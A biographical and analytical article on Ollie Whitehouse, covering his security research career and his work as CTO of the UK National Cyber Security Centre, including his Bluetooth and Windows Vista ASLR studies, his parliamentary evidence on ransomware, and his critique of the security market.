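# Ollie Whitehouse: Career, Research and Work as Chief Technology Officer of the UK National Cyber Security Centre

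## Career from the 1990s to the National Cyber Security Centre

Ollie Whitehouse is a British security researcher who became the first chief technology officer (CTO) of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in October 2023. By the usual count, he had spent 27 years in the private sector before that, first looking for flaws in other companies' products and later directing research at NCC Group, a London-listed security firm. The NCSC's chief executive announced a "Chief Technology Officer", but Whitehouse called the post "Chief Technical Officer" in a 2025 interview with Cybersecurity Magazine.

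### The NCSC and some terms of the trade

The NCSC is part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, which spun it out in 2016 to advise businesses and the public on cyber threats, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK National Cyber Security Centre Gets a New CTO*. It also deals with attacks as they happen. When the NCSC named Lindy Cameron as its chief executive, it said her responsibilities would include handling hundreds of incidents a year, the resilience of critical national infrastructure, and the risks and opportunities of new technology, according to WiredGov's *NCSC announces Lindy Cameron as new CEO* (2020).

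The agency is also the National Technical Authority for cyber security, so it gives the government's authoritative technical advice to organisations such as a department deciding how to encrypt its records or a water company that wants to control its pumps over the internet. This status has little value unless the agency employs people who understand the technology in depth. Whitehouse is responsible for maintaining the status through the NCSC's "people, research and technology impact", according to a biography from the CHERI Alliance, which promotes a more secure processor design.

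A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker can use to do something the system should not allow. A *patch* is a software update that removes one. Whitehouse wrote about both on Bugtraq, a mailing list where researchers published their findings. In *DST2K0010*, sent in June 2000, Whitehouse (2000) passed on a warning about two flaws in Ceilidh, a program for web servers. One exposed the location of the program's files on the server in a hidden field of the web page. The more serious one let an outsider use a specially crafted request to start copy after copy of the program. Each copy took 1% of the processor and 700 kilobytes of memory, so enough of them would exhaust the machine. There was no known fix. In *Update to DST2K0032*, sent that October, Whitehouse (2000) reported that the maker of the WebPlus application server had issued a patch for a flaw that leaked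 internal network addresses.

A system's *attack surface* is the parts that an attacker can reach, especially those exposed to the internet. On a phone, it includes Bluetooth and the mobile network connection as well as the web browser. *Memory safety* is a property of some programming languages and hardware that prevents programs from reading or writing memory they should not access. Without it, a program that copies too much data into a space can overwrite whatever is next to that space, and an attacker who chooses the data carefully can sometimes take over the program. Programmers call this a buffer overflow, and it is an old and common source of vulnerabilities.

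*Technical debt* is the backlog of known and unknown weaknesses that builds up when makers put short-term gains ahead of resilient products. The harm comes later and often falls on customers rather than the makers. *Secure by design* is the principle that makers should build security in from the start, so that customers do not have to add it. The principle has since entered British policy through a voluntary code of practice with 14 principles for software vendors, which the NCSC and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) launched in May 2025. NCC Group (2025) welcomed the code.

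### Before @stake

Biographies of Whitehouse differ on how long he has worked in security. In 2023 the press repeated a figure of 27 years, which implies that he started around 1996. *NCC Group's global look ahead to 2022 with Ollie Whitehouse* (Whitehouse, 2022) is consistent with this, giving him 25 years' experience, as is the CHERI Alliance's figure of "over 30 years" by 2026. But the speaker's biography for *Finding the Weak Link in Binaries* (Whitehouse, 2012), a talk at the Hack In The Box conference, goes back only "twelve or so years", to about 2000, and lists Recx, RIM, Symantec and @stake as his employers in that period.

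The two Bugtraq messages partly explain the gap. Whitehouse sent both from Delphis Consulting, a company whose security team published its own advisories, and was still there on 3 October 2000. None of the biographies mentions Delphis. The 2012 version most likely counted from @stake, the first employer that a conference audience would recognise, and left out whatever came before. The years from 1996 to 2000 still have no named employer, so only the later biographies support the early start. Their year counts are also imprecise. *Ollie Whitehouse FREng*, the Royal Academy of Engineering's profile for the 2025 fellowship, still gives "over 27 years", apparently carried over from 2023.

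### @stake, Symantec and BlackBerry

Whitehouse had moved to @stake, a security company, by 27 February 2002, when he released a set of utilities for testing WAP, an early system for bringing web pages to mobile phones (Whitehouse, 2002, *Tool Announcement*). A magazine article on wireless networks quoted him that year, giving his title as "managing security architect" (Infoconomy, 2002). By October 2003 he was Director of Security Architecture, the title he used to sign a message about a new paper on Bluetooth (Whitehouse, 2003, *@stake Whitepaper Release*). Nobody seems to have recorded exactly when he joined or left the company.

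Whitehouse then worked at Symantec, the antivirus company. The best evidence for these years is *Microsoft, Mobile, and Security* (Whitehouse, 2007), a guest post on a Microsoft blog written before a talk at BlueHat, Microsoft's security conference. In September 2007 he was an architect in Symantec's Advanced Threat Research group. He had been there for "nearly two years", so he joined around late 2005, after working in the company's Government Research group. His job was to identify threats to mobile devices and networks, which included documenting their attack surfaces. Symantec summarised some of this work on its blog and gave the rest only to its own product teams.

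Whitehouse next worked for Research In Motion (RIM), the Canadian maker of the BlackBerry, where he managed security research and assessment for Europe, the Middle East and Africa. According to the 2012 conference biography, he was there "for four years" until December 2011. That puts his move from Symantec at the end of 2007, a few months after the BlueHat talk, which is consistent with the Microsoft post. After studying other firms' products at @stake and Symantec, he now worked for a company that built phones and was responsible for their security.

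Recx is the hardest post to date. The company has existed since December 2009, according to CorpSignals' *Recx Ltd*, an entry in a commercial database of company records, so Whitehouse was still at RIM for its first two years. The biographies put Recx ahead of RIM in lists that otherwise run from newest to oldest, which suggests that he moved to Recx after RIM, in early 2012. He spent "over ten and half years" at NCC Group, according to RUSI's *Ollie Whitehouse*, a profile from the defence think tank the Royal United Services Institute. If he left NCC Group in late 2022, he must have joined by about the middle of 2012. He could therefore have worked full-time at Recx for about six months at most, unless the two jobs overlapped or he had already been involved with Recx while at RIM.

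### Ten years at NCC Group

In 2012 Whitehouse was an associate director at NCC Group, which sells security testing and advice to other organisations. He was later a technical director, with a "key and strategic role" in the firm's technical direction, according to the conference organiser 44CON. By February 2019 he was CTO. None of the biographies give the dates of his promotions. The CTO title also appears as Group CTO and Global CTO, with no sign that these were different jobs.

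As CTO he ran technical strategy, product management, research and development, and public affairs, according to an announcement by PortSwigger (2019), which makes software for testing website security. Public affairs is an unusual responsibility for a CTO. It meant that Whitehouse dealt with Parliament and the ministries as well as leading the firm's research, which probably helps explain why he was a familiar figure in government before he worked there.

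Whitehouse also continued to do technical work. According to the technology news site The Stack, he wrote blog posts about the causes of particular vulnerabilities and ways to detect attackers' tools on Windows, and said in one biography that he did applied research "in the twilight hours". Asked in a 2019 company video which skill he would like to master, he said he was trying to moderate his tendency to use overly emotive language.

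Sources differ on when Whitehouse left NCC Group, but late 2022 is the better-supported date. The Stack gave that date, and UKAuthority's *National Cyber Security Centre names new CTO*, from September 2023, also described him as CTO "until last year". Zonebourse's *Ollie Whitehouse*, a page on a financial data site, gives 20 July 2023. That is nine days after NCC Group (2023) announced Siân John as its new CTO, so the database may well have recorded the succession rather than his departure.

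### Directorships and investment advice

Whitehouse then founded BinaryFirefly, which RUSI described as a boutique advisory firm, and joined RUSI's State Threats Taskforce. According to *Ollie Whitehouse*, a profile by CSaP, a science and policy centre at Cambridge, he spent the rest of his working time on non-executive directorships and advising investors, all connected with British interests in cyber security. A non-executive director sits on a company's board and helps set its strategy but does not manage it day to day.

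The directorship at PortSwigger is the best documented. The company announced it on 28 February 2019, when it had over 15,000 customers in 130 countries, and Whitehouse held it alongside his job at NCC Group for more than three years. The CHERI Alliance and Terrapinn's *Ollie Whitehouse*, a conference biography, both list him as a non-executive director of Interrupt Labs, another security company. However, he is not among the six past and present officers of Interrupt Labs Limited listed in the official register at Companies House. He may have sat on the board of a related company, or the title may have been informal.

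According to Zonebourse, he advised Ten Eleven Ventures, a Californian venture capital firm, from January 2023 and was a director of Bristol Innovations from April 2022. Two of the biographies mention "1011 Venture Capital", which is evidently Ten Eleven Ventures. He held these positions before joining the NCSC. Zonebourse still lists several of them as current, but CSaP, the CHERI Alliance and Terrapinn all describe them as past roles.

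### An adviser to government since 2013

Whitehouse was already well known in Whitehall by this time. The Record reported in *UK cyber agency announces Ollie Whitehouse as its first ever CTO* that he had been an independent adviser to the NCSC's Research Advisory Panel since 2013. The NCSC did not exist until 2016, so the panel, or his place on something like it, presumably goes back to one of the GCHQ teams from which the agency grew.

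Whitehouse also sat on the science advisory councils of the Home Office and the police, and took part in Industry 100, a scheme that brings people from companies into the NCSC part-time. He chaired DSIT's Cyber Technology External Advisory Group, and Terrapinn still listed him as the group's "current Chair" after he joined the NCSC. Outside government, he advised the Institution of Engineering and Technology on cyber security, served on the advisory board of Cyber Security Challenge UK and, according to The Org's *Ollie Whitehouse*, mentored start-ups at the CyLon incubator. He gave oral evidence to a parliamentary committee on national security in 2017 and 2022, and campaigned for reform of the Computer Misuse Act, the main British law against hacking.

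For most of that decade, he advised the state on cyber security while working for a company that sold security services. This is normal in Britain because private firms have much of the expertise, which is why schemes like Industry 100 exist. The NCSC also had years to judge him before it offered him a job.

### The appointment

The NCSC announced the appointment on 1 September 2023, and Whitehouse took up the post in late October. The position was new, though Computer Weekly, in *NCSC names ex-NCC man as new CTO*, described it as a partial replacement for that of Ian Levy, the agency's technical director, who had left for Amazon after more than two decades in government. The Record dated Levy's departure to 2022, but Infosecurity Magazine dated it to February 2023. Whitehouse took over some of Levy's duties on the management board, including maintaining the agency's standing as National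 Technical Authority. The NCSC also wanted the new CTO to widen the supply of expert staff and to anticipate new technology.

In a statement that Computer Weekly quoted, Whitehouse cited years of close work with the agency since its founding and called its mission "crucial".

The profession seems to have welcomed Whitehouse's appointment, judging by the first few days. Rob Stemp, the chief executive of Red Maple Technologies, wrote on LinkedIn that many cyber professionals in the UK would be "giving a big sigh of relief tonight" and added, "Right person, right role. Doesn't always happen." The Stack, which quoted him, reported a warm welcome from many leading heads of security and attributed it to Whitehouse's technical depth and his appreciation of both attack and defence. It also found an older LinkedIn recommendation in which a colleague wrote that his "knowledge of software security appears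 to exceed that of most governments". This is fairly weak evidence of what the profession thought, because people rarely criticise new appointments on LinkedIn and security firms have reason to be polite about someone who will advise the government on their field. Stemp's relief did have a specific basis, however, since Levy had been a respected technical figure and the agency could have replaced him with an administrator.

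The Record called Whitehouse's appointment a coup for the public sector because private companies pay much more. Earlier in 2023 the deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, had told the CyberUK conference in Belfast that a cyber specialist could earn "five to seven times, if not more" for the same role in a private company. Ciaran Martin, the NCSC's founding chief executive, told The Record that the state could not match such salaries and that it would be a national scandal if it tried. He said that some government work is "inherently interesting" and that thousands of highly qualified people stay at GCHQ because the job matters to them.

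In 2025 the Royal Academy of Engineering elected Whitehouse a fellow, crediting him with nine patents and research publications on attack and defence. He is also a chartered member of the UK Cyber Security Council, the field's professional body. He was still the NCSC's chief technology officer in March 2026, when he gave a keynote in Cambridge on the value of CHERI, a way of building memory safety into the processor.

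## Security research and policy work before government

In much of his published research, Whitehouse tested whether security features in products already on the market worked. He examined the hidden mode of Bluetooth phones in 2003 and a memory defence in Windows Vista in 2007. At NCC Group he turned more towards catching intruders and began telling Parliament why so much software was insecure.

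### Finding hidden Bluetooth devices

*War Nibbling* (2003), a paper Whitehouse wrote at @stake, reported that many manufacturers had turned off their Bluetooth devices' other protections and relied only on "non-discoverable" mode, in which a device ignores general requests from nearby devices. Whitehouse doubted that this mode hid very much. Paired devices still need to request a name or a list of services from each other, so he expected a non-discoverable device to reply to a request sent directly to its address, and his test confirmed that it did.

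An attacker would still have to know the address, so Whitehouse wrote RedFang, a program that tried addresses from one chip maker's block until a device answered. A June 2003 news report, passed on by the mailing list Information Security News, called it the first hacking tool aimed at Bluetooth. TDK, which used that block for its products, estimated that a search would take 11 hours. Whitehouse replied that eight USB adapters working at once could cut this to about 90 minutes. His arithmetic is right, but the figure covers only one manufacturer's addresses, and for most phones the attacker has to stay within about 10 metres throughout the search. That is easier in an office, where people leave phones on their desks all day. Whitehouse had found more than 25 devices with one scan of a 10-by-7-metre open-plan room.

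A Nokia 6310i phone then gave Whitehouse a list of its services without any authentication, including fax, dial-up networking and the link to Nokia's PC software. This leaked information but fell well short of giving him control of the phone. The strictest Bluetooth security mode would have stopped him at that point. He still advised people to hide their devices and regularly check the list of paired devices. In ESJ's *How to Stop Bluetooth Insecurities* (2003), he warned that the risks would "proliferate as adoption becomes more widespread". He understood that the next version, Bluetooth 1.2, would deal with the weakness. Whitehouse had announced the paper as the first of two, and in 2004 he presented a broader survey of Bluetooth security at the CanSecWest conference.

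### Measuring randomness in Windows Vista

Someone who exploits a buffer overflow usually needs to know where things are in the program's memory. Address space layout randomization (ASLR) makes this harder by loading the parts of a program at unpredictable addresses. The vulnerability remains, but an attack that assumes the wrong address will normally just crash the program. Vista was the first version of Windows to use ASLR by default.

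Others had measured address space layout randomization in test versions of Windows Vista, but with few samples and without restarting the machine. Restarts mattered because Vista chose the position of a program's code only once per boot. For *An Analysis of Address Space Layout Randomization on Windows Vista* (Whitehouse, 2007), Whitehouse wrote a small program that recorded six of its own memory addresses, then set a computer to run it and restart 11,500 times over twelve days.

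The addresses came from several areas of memory. The *stack* holds the working data of running functions, and the *heap* supplies memory on request. The *image* is the program's own code. The *Process Environment Block* (PEB) is a structure in which Windows keeps information about the running program.

| Area of memory | Positions in Microsoft's design | Positions Whitehouse observed |
|---|---|---|
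| Stack | 16,384 | 8,568 |
| Heap, using malloc | at least 32 | 192 |
| Heap, using HeapAlloc | at least 32 | 95 |
| Heap, using CreateHeap | at least 32 | 209 |
| Image | 256 | 255 |
| PEB | 16 | 13 |

The results for the stack were good, with addresses spread almost evenly, although 11,500 runs were too few to show the full range. The heap results were odder, because a program that requested memory through HeapAlloc, Microsoft's own function, got about half as many possible addresses as one that used malloc, the standard C function. Developers who followed Microsoft's interface more closely could therefore get less protection.

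An attacker's chance of guessing where the PEB is depends on how often each position is used, as well as on the number of positions. If a structure has n equally likely positions, a single guess succeeds with probability 1/n, which is 6.25% for 16 positions. If some positions are more likely than others, an attacker who knows this will guess the most common one, and will succeed as often as it comes up. In Whitehouse's data, one PEB address came up in 25% of runs, so guessing it would succeed four times as often as it would with 16 equally likely positions. A second address came up in another 10% of runs, so two guesses would succeed 35% of the time instead of 12.5%.

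The repeats point the same way. The chance that two runs in a row give the same address is the sum of the squares of the individual probabilities. For the PEB that is 0.25² + 0.10², plus a little under 0.04 if the other eleven addresses share the remaining 65% equally. The total is about 0.11, or roughly 1,275 repeats in 11,500 runs. Whitehouse counted 1,322, against an expected 719 for 16 equally likely addresses. (His conclusion gives the PEB fewer repeats than expected, which contradicts his own count and is presumably a slip.)

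This bias helped only attacks that needed to find the PEB. The image's location was much closer to random, with a milder bias, but all programs used the same offset until the next restart so that they could share libraries in memory. An attacker who learned the offset from one program could therefore use it against another.

Microsoft acknowledged the problems with the PEB and the image and attributed them to a weakness in the implementation. One of its engineers had reviewed the research before publication. The company was more defensive in public. Russ Humphries, a senior product manager, said that none of Vista's security features was meant as a "Silver Bullet", according to Computerwoche's *Symantec offers mixed grades for Vista security*. But Microsoft also said it was investigating the ASLR problem further.

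Later versions of Windows extended ASLR. Windows 8, released in 2012, could place 64-bit programs across a far larger range of addresses, which made guessing their location much less practical. By 2020, attackers had to get past ASLR to exploit virtually any modern memory corruption vulnerability, according to *Six Facts about Address Space Layout Randomization on Windows* (Thompson, 2020).

### Checking programs without their source code

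Vista applied full ASLR only to programs that opted in through a single bit in the file header, so anyone with the file could check for the defence without seeing the source code. Whitehouse also looked for a second defence, GS, which puts a secret value on the stack and stops the program if an overflow has changed it. For *GS and ASLR in Windows Vista* (Whitehouse, 2007), he set out to develop a way to identify which of Vista's own programs lacked GS. The project also produced a study of Vista's network attack surface, which Whitehouse wrote with three others. *윈도우 비스타 보안 기술 분석* (오 and 장, 2007), a Korean review of Symantec's work on Vista, cites the study.

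Whitehouse extended the approach to other operating systems, file formats and compilers in his 2012 talk *Finding the Weak Link in Binaries*. He said that knowing which programs lack the available defences helps researchers find targets where any vulnerability will be easier to exploit, and helps security teams see where they need other protection. Checking for defences does not establish that a program without them is vulnerable, or that the ones it has work well. For example, a tool that only checked whether Vista randomised the PEB would have found that it did, but not how well.

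His other talk that year was *Software Security Austerity*, which 44CON lists with the subtitle "Software security debt in modern software development". The comparison with debt is useful because it attributes weak security to choices about money and time as well as to programmers' mistakes. However, companies have no record of how much security debt they have built up. In 2013 Whitehouse ran a workshop at the same conference on threat modelling, the practice of working out how someone might attack an application. Doing this early enough is one way to avoid security debt.

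### Tripwires at NCC Group

Several of Whitehouse's posts on NCC Group's research blog deal with intruders who are already inside a network, where better software defences do not help much. "One true constant (until someone schools me)", he wrote, is that intruders need memory from which to run their code, even if only briefly. The company released a free Windows tool to help spot unusual changes in such memory.

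Another post concerns *vectored exception handlers*, functions that a Windows program can register to run when an error occurs. Plenty of legitimate software uses them, but an intruder can also register one to take control whenever the error happens. Whitehouse documented a method for listing the processes that use these handlers and picking out handlers that look wrong, such as one that points to memory with no program file behind it. Some legitimate software also looks strange, so the list is of little use unless a defender knows what is normal on the machine.

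A *canary*, a decoy that nobody has a good reason to touch, avoids most of that problem. Ransomware criminals often shut down backup and security services before they encrypt a victim's files, so Whitehouse and his colleagues built a prototype dummy Windows service that raises an alarm and can trigger a response to limit the damage before the encryption has gone far. They built a second prototype that looks like an installed program, to catch intruders who uninstall security products. False alarms should be rare because ordinary users leave the decoys alone, but an intruder who recognises a canary can avoid it.

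In another post, Whitehouse introduced "anti-fuzzing". Fuzzing, a standard way to find vulnerabilities, means feeding a program large amounts of malformed input to see what breaks. He proposed that software should deliberately misbehave and mislead anyone fuzzing it, so that attackers would get less for their effort. The drawback is that this would also hinder friendly researchers who use fuzzing.

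In June 2017 a client asked NCC Group to rebuild NotPetya, a destructive computer worm, with monitoring and safeguards in place of the part that destroyed data. The client wanted to know how much damage the original would have done to it. NCC Group also co-wrote a draft with the NCSC for the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, on how defenders can use the traces attackers leave behind.

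### Evidence to Parliament on markets and ransomware

Whitehouse first appeared before the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy, a group of MPs and peers, on 27 March 2017. Richard Horne, then at PwC and later the NCSC's chief executive, testified alongside him. Whitehouse said that the free market "will make money, which is a wonderful thing", but that buyers did not treat security as a key point when choosing a product (Joint Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2017). He wanted more investment in resilience, the ability to recover from successful attacks.

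The sharpest exchange was about Huawei, the Chinese maker of network equipment. Lord West asked how dangerous it was that so many British systems used the company's products. Whitehouse answered that accidental weaknesses outnumbered deliberate backdoors by an order of magnitude, because quality assurance and good design often made no commercial sense. He said some of what people blamed on malice was "pure neglect". West complained that this did not answer the question. His objection was reasonable, because a backdoor gives one hostile state access it can rely on, while an accidental flaw must first be found. Backdoors could therefore be the greater risk even if they are rarer. Whitehouse agreed that backdoors were an issue, but replied that a state able to plant them could also exploit accidental flaws, and that Britain had a compensating control in the team that reviewed Huawei's code.

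Whitehouse thought regulatory requirements should depend on how critical a firm is to the country. His model was the Bank of England, which asked financial institutions every three to five years for independent evidence that they could withstand a simulated attack, and let them decide how. Lord Powell, who sat on several American boards, said companies already took security seriously out of self-interest. Whitehouse replied that American firms faced a more punitive environment, in which they could be sued. NCC Group sold security testing, so it stood to gain from rules of the kind he praised, though that does not make his argument wrong. Horne, whose firm also advised companies on security, was warier, fearing that detailed requirements would turn into a compliance exercise.

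Whitehouse said it would be "very dangerous" to base a military response on technical evidence of who was behind an attack, since an attacker can copy another group's methods. Brandon Valeriano, a political scientist at Cardiff University, called this an overstatement. Valeriano thought tracing an attack was the easy part and proving who had ordered it was hard. Whitehouse also agreed with Lord Harris that weakening end-to-end encryption would give criminals far more options. NCC Group later said in *UK Parliament's Joint Committee publish government response to UK's National Security Strategy* (NCC Group, 2019) that his evidence had informed the committee's recommendations.

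He returned on 28 November 2022, still as NCC Group's CTO, for an inquiry into ransomware. He told the committee that US reports of suspected payments had reached $1.2 billion in 2021, three times the previous year's total, and that more than half of the activity came from Russia. But the number of victims named on criminals' leak sites had fallen by 7% to 10% between 2021 and 2022, according to the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy's *Oral evidence* (2022). Sadie Creese, a professor of cyber security at Oxford, pointed out that leak sites reveal only the groups that use them. Whitehouse accepted that the data were incomplete but doubted that better figures would change the conclusion, because the problem was already plainly large.

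He worried most about small organisations. Britain had no "equivalent of universal healthcare for cyber", he said, and it was unclear who would help if 100 three-person organisations fell victim at once. He also wanted organisations to report near misses, as airlines do, and to get some protection and credit for doing so. Otherwise, he argued, they would leave reporting to expensive lawyers and disclose as little as the law allowed.

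Whitehouse opposed a ban on ransom payments. He argued that it would criminalise victims and push the attacks onto foreign suppliers, whose own laws might let them pay. Britain would still suffer the effects but lose control over the response. This is a reasonable worry about a ban in one country, though he offered no estimate of how many attacks would move abroad and how many would become unprofitable. Creese shared the worry, but wanted to reduce the profits from the crime by making the money harder to move and hide. Whitehouse agreed "wholeheartedly" and suggested sanctions against companies that handle the payments.

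The committee published its report in December 2023, after he had joined the NCSC. NCC Group's *News reaction* (2023) reports that the committee urged ministers to make ransomware "a more pressing political priority", and its headline says the committee adopted the company's recommendations.

### Reforming the Computer Misuse Act

The Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation, whatever the motive. Whitehouse told The Stack in 2020 that threat intelligence and security researchers often cannot get permission because of the nature of their work. For example, investigators who trace an attack to a criminal's server may need the criminal's permission to access it.

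He made the case at greater length to a parliamentary group in January 2021, as recorded in the APPG on Cyber Security's *Meeting on the Computer Misuse Act* (2021). He said the law had made sense 30 years earlier, but private companies now did much of the work of responding to attacks. Competitors abroad could do things that NCC Group could not, so the company also had a commercial interest in reform. Whitehouse noted that 17,000 reported cases of computer misuse had led to only 54 prosecutions in 2019, about one in 300. That is a poor record against criminals. It also suggests that researchers are unlikely to end up in court, and that the law does its damage mainly by discouraging people. Daniel Cuthbert, a security researcher convicted under the Act, told the meeting that many people in Britain had been put off reporting flaws.

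Robert Carolina, a lawyer at Royal Holloway, University of London, raised the main objection. He asked how a statute could separate legitimate research from criminal hacking when the two can look identical. Under an "I know it when I see it" standard, people could not know in advance what was legal. Carolina thought it might be better to tie criminal liability to the harm, or risk of harm, that a person causes. Whitehouse pointed to Dutch cases in which the courts had looked at whether the person shared the vulnerability and how far they had exploited it.

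John Child, a criminal lawyer at Birmingham, had a more developed answer. His research network proposed a public-interest defence that would require the accused to prove that the access was in the public interest, not just that they sincerely believed it was. This largely answers Carolina's objection, because a criminal could not escape conviction just by claiming to be a researcher. But an honest researcher might still have to persuade a jury, so the defence would offer little reassurance to someone deciding whether to test a system.

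Reform of the Act has since become government policy. In 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government would introduce a statutory defence for researchers. In February 2026 the opposition's Ben Spencer was still seeking a formal review of whether one was needed (TheyWorkForYou, *New Clause 18*, 2026). The King's Speech in May included reform of the Act, which Computer Weekly reported would form part of the National Security Bill. The government also wanted new police powers, including a "Cyber Crime Risk Order", according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026).

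The CyberUp Campaign, which had lobbied for the change, called this a "genuine turning point" in *Campaign welcomes King's Speech commitment to update the Computer Misuse Act*, but said the test was whether the bill would contain a clear and workable defence for vulnerability research and threat intelligence. Some specialists expected that it would not, warning that the planned protection might cover only a very small group of researchers, according to The Mainstream's *UK cybercrime law reform proposals face criticism from security experts*.

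## The NCSC post and the argument that the technology market fails

Whitehouse told MPs in 2017 that buyers did not treat security as a key factor in choosing a product. As the NCSC's chief technology officer, he has developed that point into his main public argument, that companies know how to make secure technology but have too little reason to do it.

### The work of the chief technology officer

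The NCSC had more than 250 researchers when Whitehouse arrived. In December 2023, a few weeks into the job, he said the CTO had to make sure the agency had the skills to do its research and to work with academic and commercial partners, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC's Ollie Whitehouse on Why Cybersecurity is Essential, Not Optional*. He expected to spend a third of his time directing the researchers, a third representing the NCSC as its most senior technologist, and a third working with partners. He also set aside three hours every Friday afternoon for training.

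Whitehouse planned to spend three to four months learning about the organisation and then pursue two priorities. One was a second phase of Active Cyber Defence (ACD), the NCSC's programme of free security services. The other was to give the market clearer signals about problems it was not solving, so that investors and entrepreneurs could step in. He worried about a gap in the response to attacks on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and turbines. He estimated that no more than four to six British companies could handle such attacks at scale, and he was not sure the country could sustain its response to a major incident for more than a few weeks.

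Most of the ACD services dated from 2017, and the NCSC had aimed them mainly at the public sector. One of them, which blocks connections to websites known to be malicious, had handled more than 2.5 trillion requests by the time of the NCSC (2024) annual review. In August 2024 Whitehouse and Jonathon Ellison, the agency's director of national resilience, published *Introducing Active Cyber Defence 2.0*, which set two principles for the next phase. The NCSC would provide a service only where the market could not, and it would try to hand most of its successful new services to another part of government or to a company within three years. They planned to start with three existing services that help organisations check their attack surface, and to run experiments alongside companies that sold similar tools.

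Progress since then looks slow. In October 2025, almost two years after Whitehouse had called the second phase upcoming, RUSI still described the NCSC as "exploring" it. But he had never presented it as the main solution. In a 2024 speech reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Current Market Forces Disincentivizing Cybersecurity, Says NCSC CTO*, he said ACD 2.0 would "buy us some time against certain classes of actors" while the agency tackled bigger problems.

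The NCSC used its invitation to attack-surface companies to tell suppliers what it wanted, which was the kind of market signal Whitehouse had promised. But the second priority seems mostly to have grown into a broader criticism of the market. In 2023 he wanted to show investors where the gaps were, but by May 2024 he was arguing that the market would not reward anyone for filling them.

### Speeches and a newsletter

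His first major speech in the post was a keynote, "Industrializing Cyber Defense in an Asymmetric World", at the security conference Black Hat Europe in December 2023. He said that seat belts are not a premium feature and that customers should stop tolerating vendors who sell security as one. He also called ending phishing the profession's most critical challenge, but admitted afterwards that he did not know how to do it. In a press release, *National Cyber Security Centre CTO*, the NCSC nevertheless described his May 2024 speech at CYBERUK, the government's annual cyber security conference, as his "first major public address" in the post. In 2025 he spoke at CYBERUK again and gave a keynote on the future of telecommunications at a conference run by ETSI, a European standards body.

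The weekly newsletter *CTO at NCSC Summary* collects items from blueteamsec, an online community for people who defend networks, and adds comments in the first person. It is signed only with the account name, ctoatncsc, but the title leaves little doubt that Whitehouse writes it. It was still running in July 2026, when one issue led with a report that 323 organisations had reported a ransomware attack in the year to March, more than half of them small or medium-sized. Most of the newsletter is a reading list, so it is a better guide to what interests him than to his views on policy.

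### Why secure products do not pay

At CYBERUK 2024 Whitehouse started from the claim that the industry already has the knowledge it needs. He pointed to 40,000 vulnerabilities registered in 2023 and 29,000 disclosed, both up 14% on the year before, according to IT Pro's *NCSC CTO says what everyone is thinking about software security*. Those totals are fairly weak evidence, since they also go up when more people look for flaws. His better example was that attackers were exploiting security products that contained types of flaw known for "over 70 years or 24 years, depending on how you count". Ignorance is not a good explanation if companies still ship a mistake decades after learning how to prevent it.

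The NCSC's 2024 review describes an "information asymmetry", in which the seller knows much more than the customer about a product's quality. Suppose two firewalls have the same features and price, but one maker spent a year removing memory errors and the other did not. The customer cannot see the difference, so the careful maker cannot charge more for the extra work and gets to market later. Whitehouse called value and cost "the enemy of cybersecurity" because the market still responded mainly to them.

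Software makers also may not bear the losses that their insecure products cause. Suppose rewriting a product securely would cost its maker £1 million and save customers £5 million in losses. Together, they would be £4 million better off, but if the rewrite brought in only £300,000 of extra profit, the maker would lose £700,000. Software contracts make this worse because they usually let the maker disclaim responsibility for damage done by attackers, according to Computer Weekly's *Why the UK needs to fix its broken IT security market*.

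Better information solves the problem of hidden quality, but not the problem of misplaced costs. A customer who can see that a product is safer will pay to avoid their own losses, but has less reason to pay to protect other people. Computer Weekly also reported academic research that found businesses and individuals would pay more for secure software, but only up to a limit.

Whitehouse also blamed owners and boards. He said some investors had bought technology companies and kept selling 15-year-old products without updating them, while directors suffering from "cyber fatigue" preferred three-year programmes to long-term investment. Gareth Pritchard, the CTO of the security firm Sapphire, agreed that market forces would not clear the technical debt as long as boards saw security as a "one and done" project.

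A year later, at the CYBERUK 2025 technical plenary, Whitehouse argued that the market was "non-functional", in the words of *NCSC*, an article by the cryptography company PQShield. In June, he and Paul W, the NCSC's principal technical director, wrote in a blog post called "Sausages and incentives" that the cost of underinvestment falls "downstream" on customers, insurers, the government and wider society. In The Record's *UK cyber agency pushes for 'strategic policy agenda' as government efforts stall*, the journalist Alexander Martin saw growing exasperation in the post. The post repeated a call from the NCSC's 2024 review for "a strategic policy agenda" to change the market.

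The argument has some weaknesses. "We know how to build secure products" is true of only some types of flaw. Even the Biden administration's cyber security strategy, which proposed making software companies liable, accepted that the most advanced security programmes cannot prevent every vulnerability. Customers are also responsible for some of the harm. RUSI's *A Crossroads for UK Cyber Strategy* agrees that vendors rarely have an incentive to invest in security, but the first problem it lists is that too many organisations do not meet minimum standards themselves. A more careful vendor cannot do much for a customer who never installs its patches. A buyer who knowingly takes a cheaper, weaker product and bears all the losses has simply made a choice. The case for intervening is therefore strongest where buyers cannot judge the product or where other people get hurt, as when an attack on a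 hospital's supplier delays operations.

### Making security visible

The NCSC's 2024 review proposed four ways to change incentives: liability, financial rewards, transparency and a common baseline agreed across the industry. Whitehouse and Paul W used much the same list in 2025.

Whitehouse thinks much of this depends on evidence that does not yet exist. He said at CYBERUK in 2024 that "we don't have the evidence for how to build a resilient country writ large", and complained that security products often failed to do what their makers claimed. The NCSC was piloting its Cyber Resilience Testing service, which assesses how well a connected product resists attack from a less trusted network such as the internet. The service also examines how the maker develops and supports the product, which a customer would find very hard to check alone.

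Transparency starts with the software bill of materials (SBOM), a list of the components in a program. Whitehouse thinks these lists are useful but incomplete. He told Cybersecurity Magazine that they identify third-party code and its version but don't cover the maker's own code. A product could have a clean SBOM even if its maker's code was 20 years old and written in a memory-unsafe language, with only 4% of it touched in the last two years. He wanted transparency to extend to the chips, since their designs can include parts from other companies, sometimes in countries that Britain may not fully trust.

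He also wants companies to measure their technical debt and record it on the balance sheet, where investors would see it. This would be hard to do well because much of the debt consists of undiscovered flaws, so a company that searched its code thoroughly could report more debt than a careless competitor. A workable measure would probably have to be based on things like the code's age and language, as in his SBOM example, rather than on known flaws.

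Whitehouse would rather have one good global standard than "54 subtly different" national ones. His example was the privileged access workstation, a locked-down computer for people who administer a network. Britain's code of practice for telecoms companies relied on the term without defining it, so the NCSC worked with others at ETSI to write a definition that equipment makers anywhere could use.

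### CHERI

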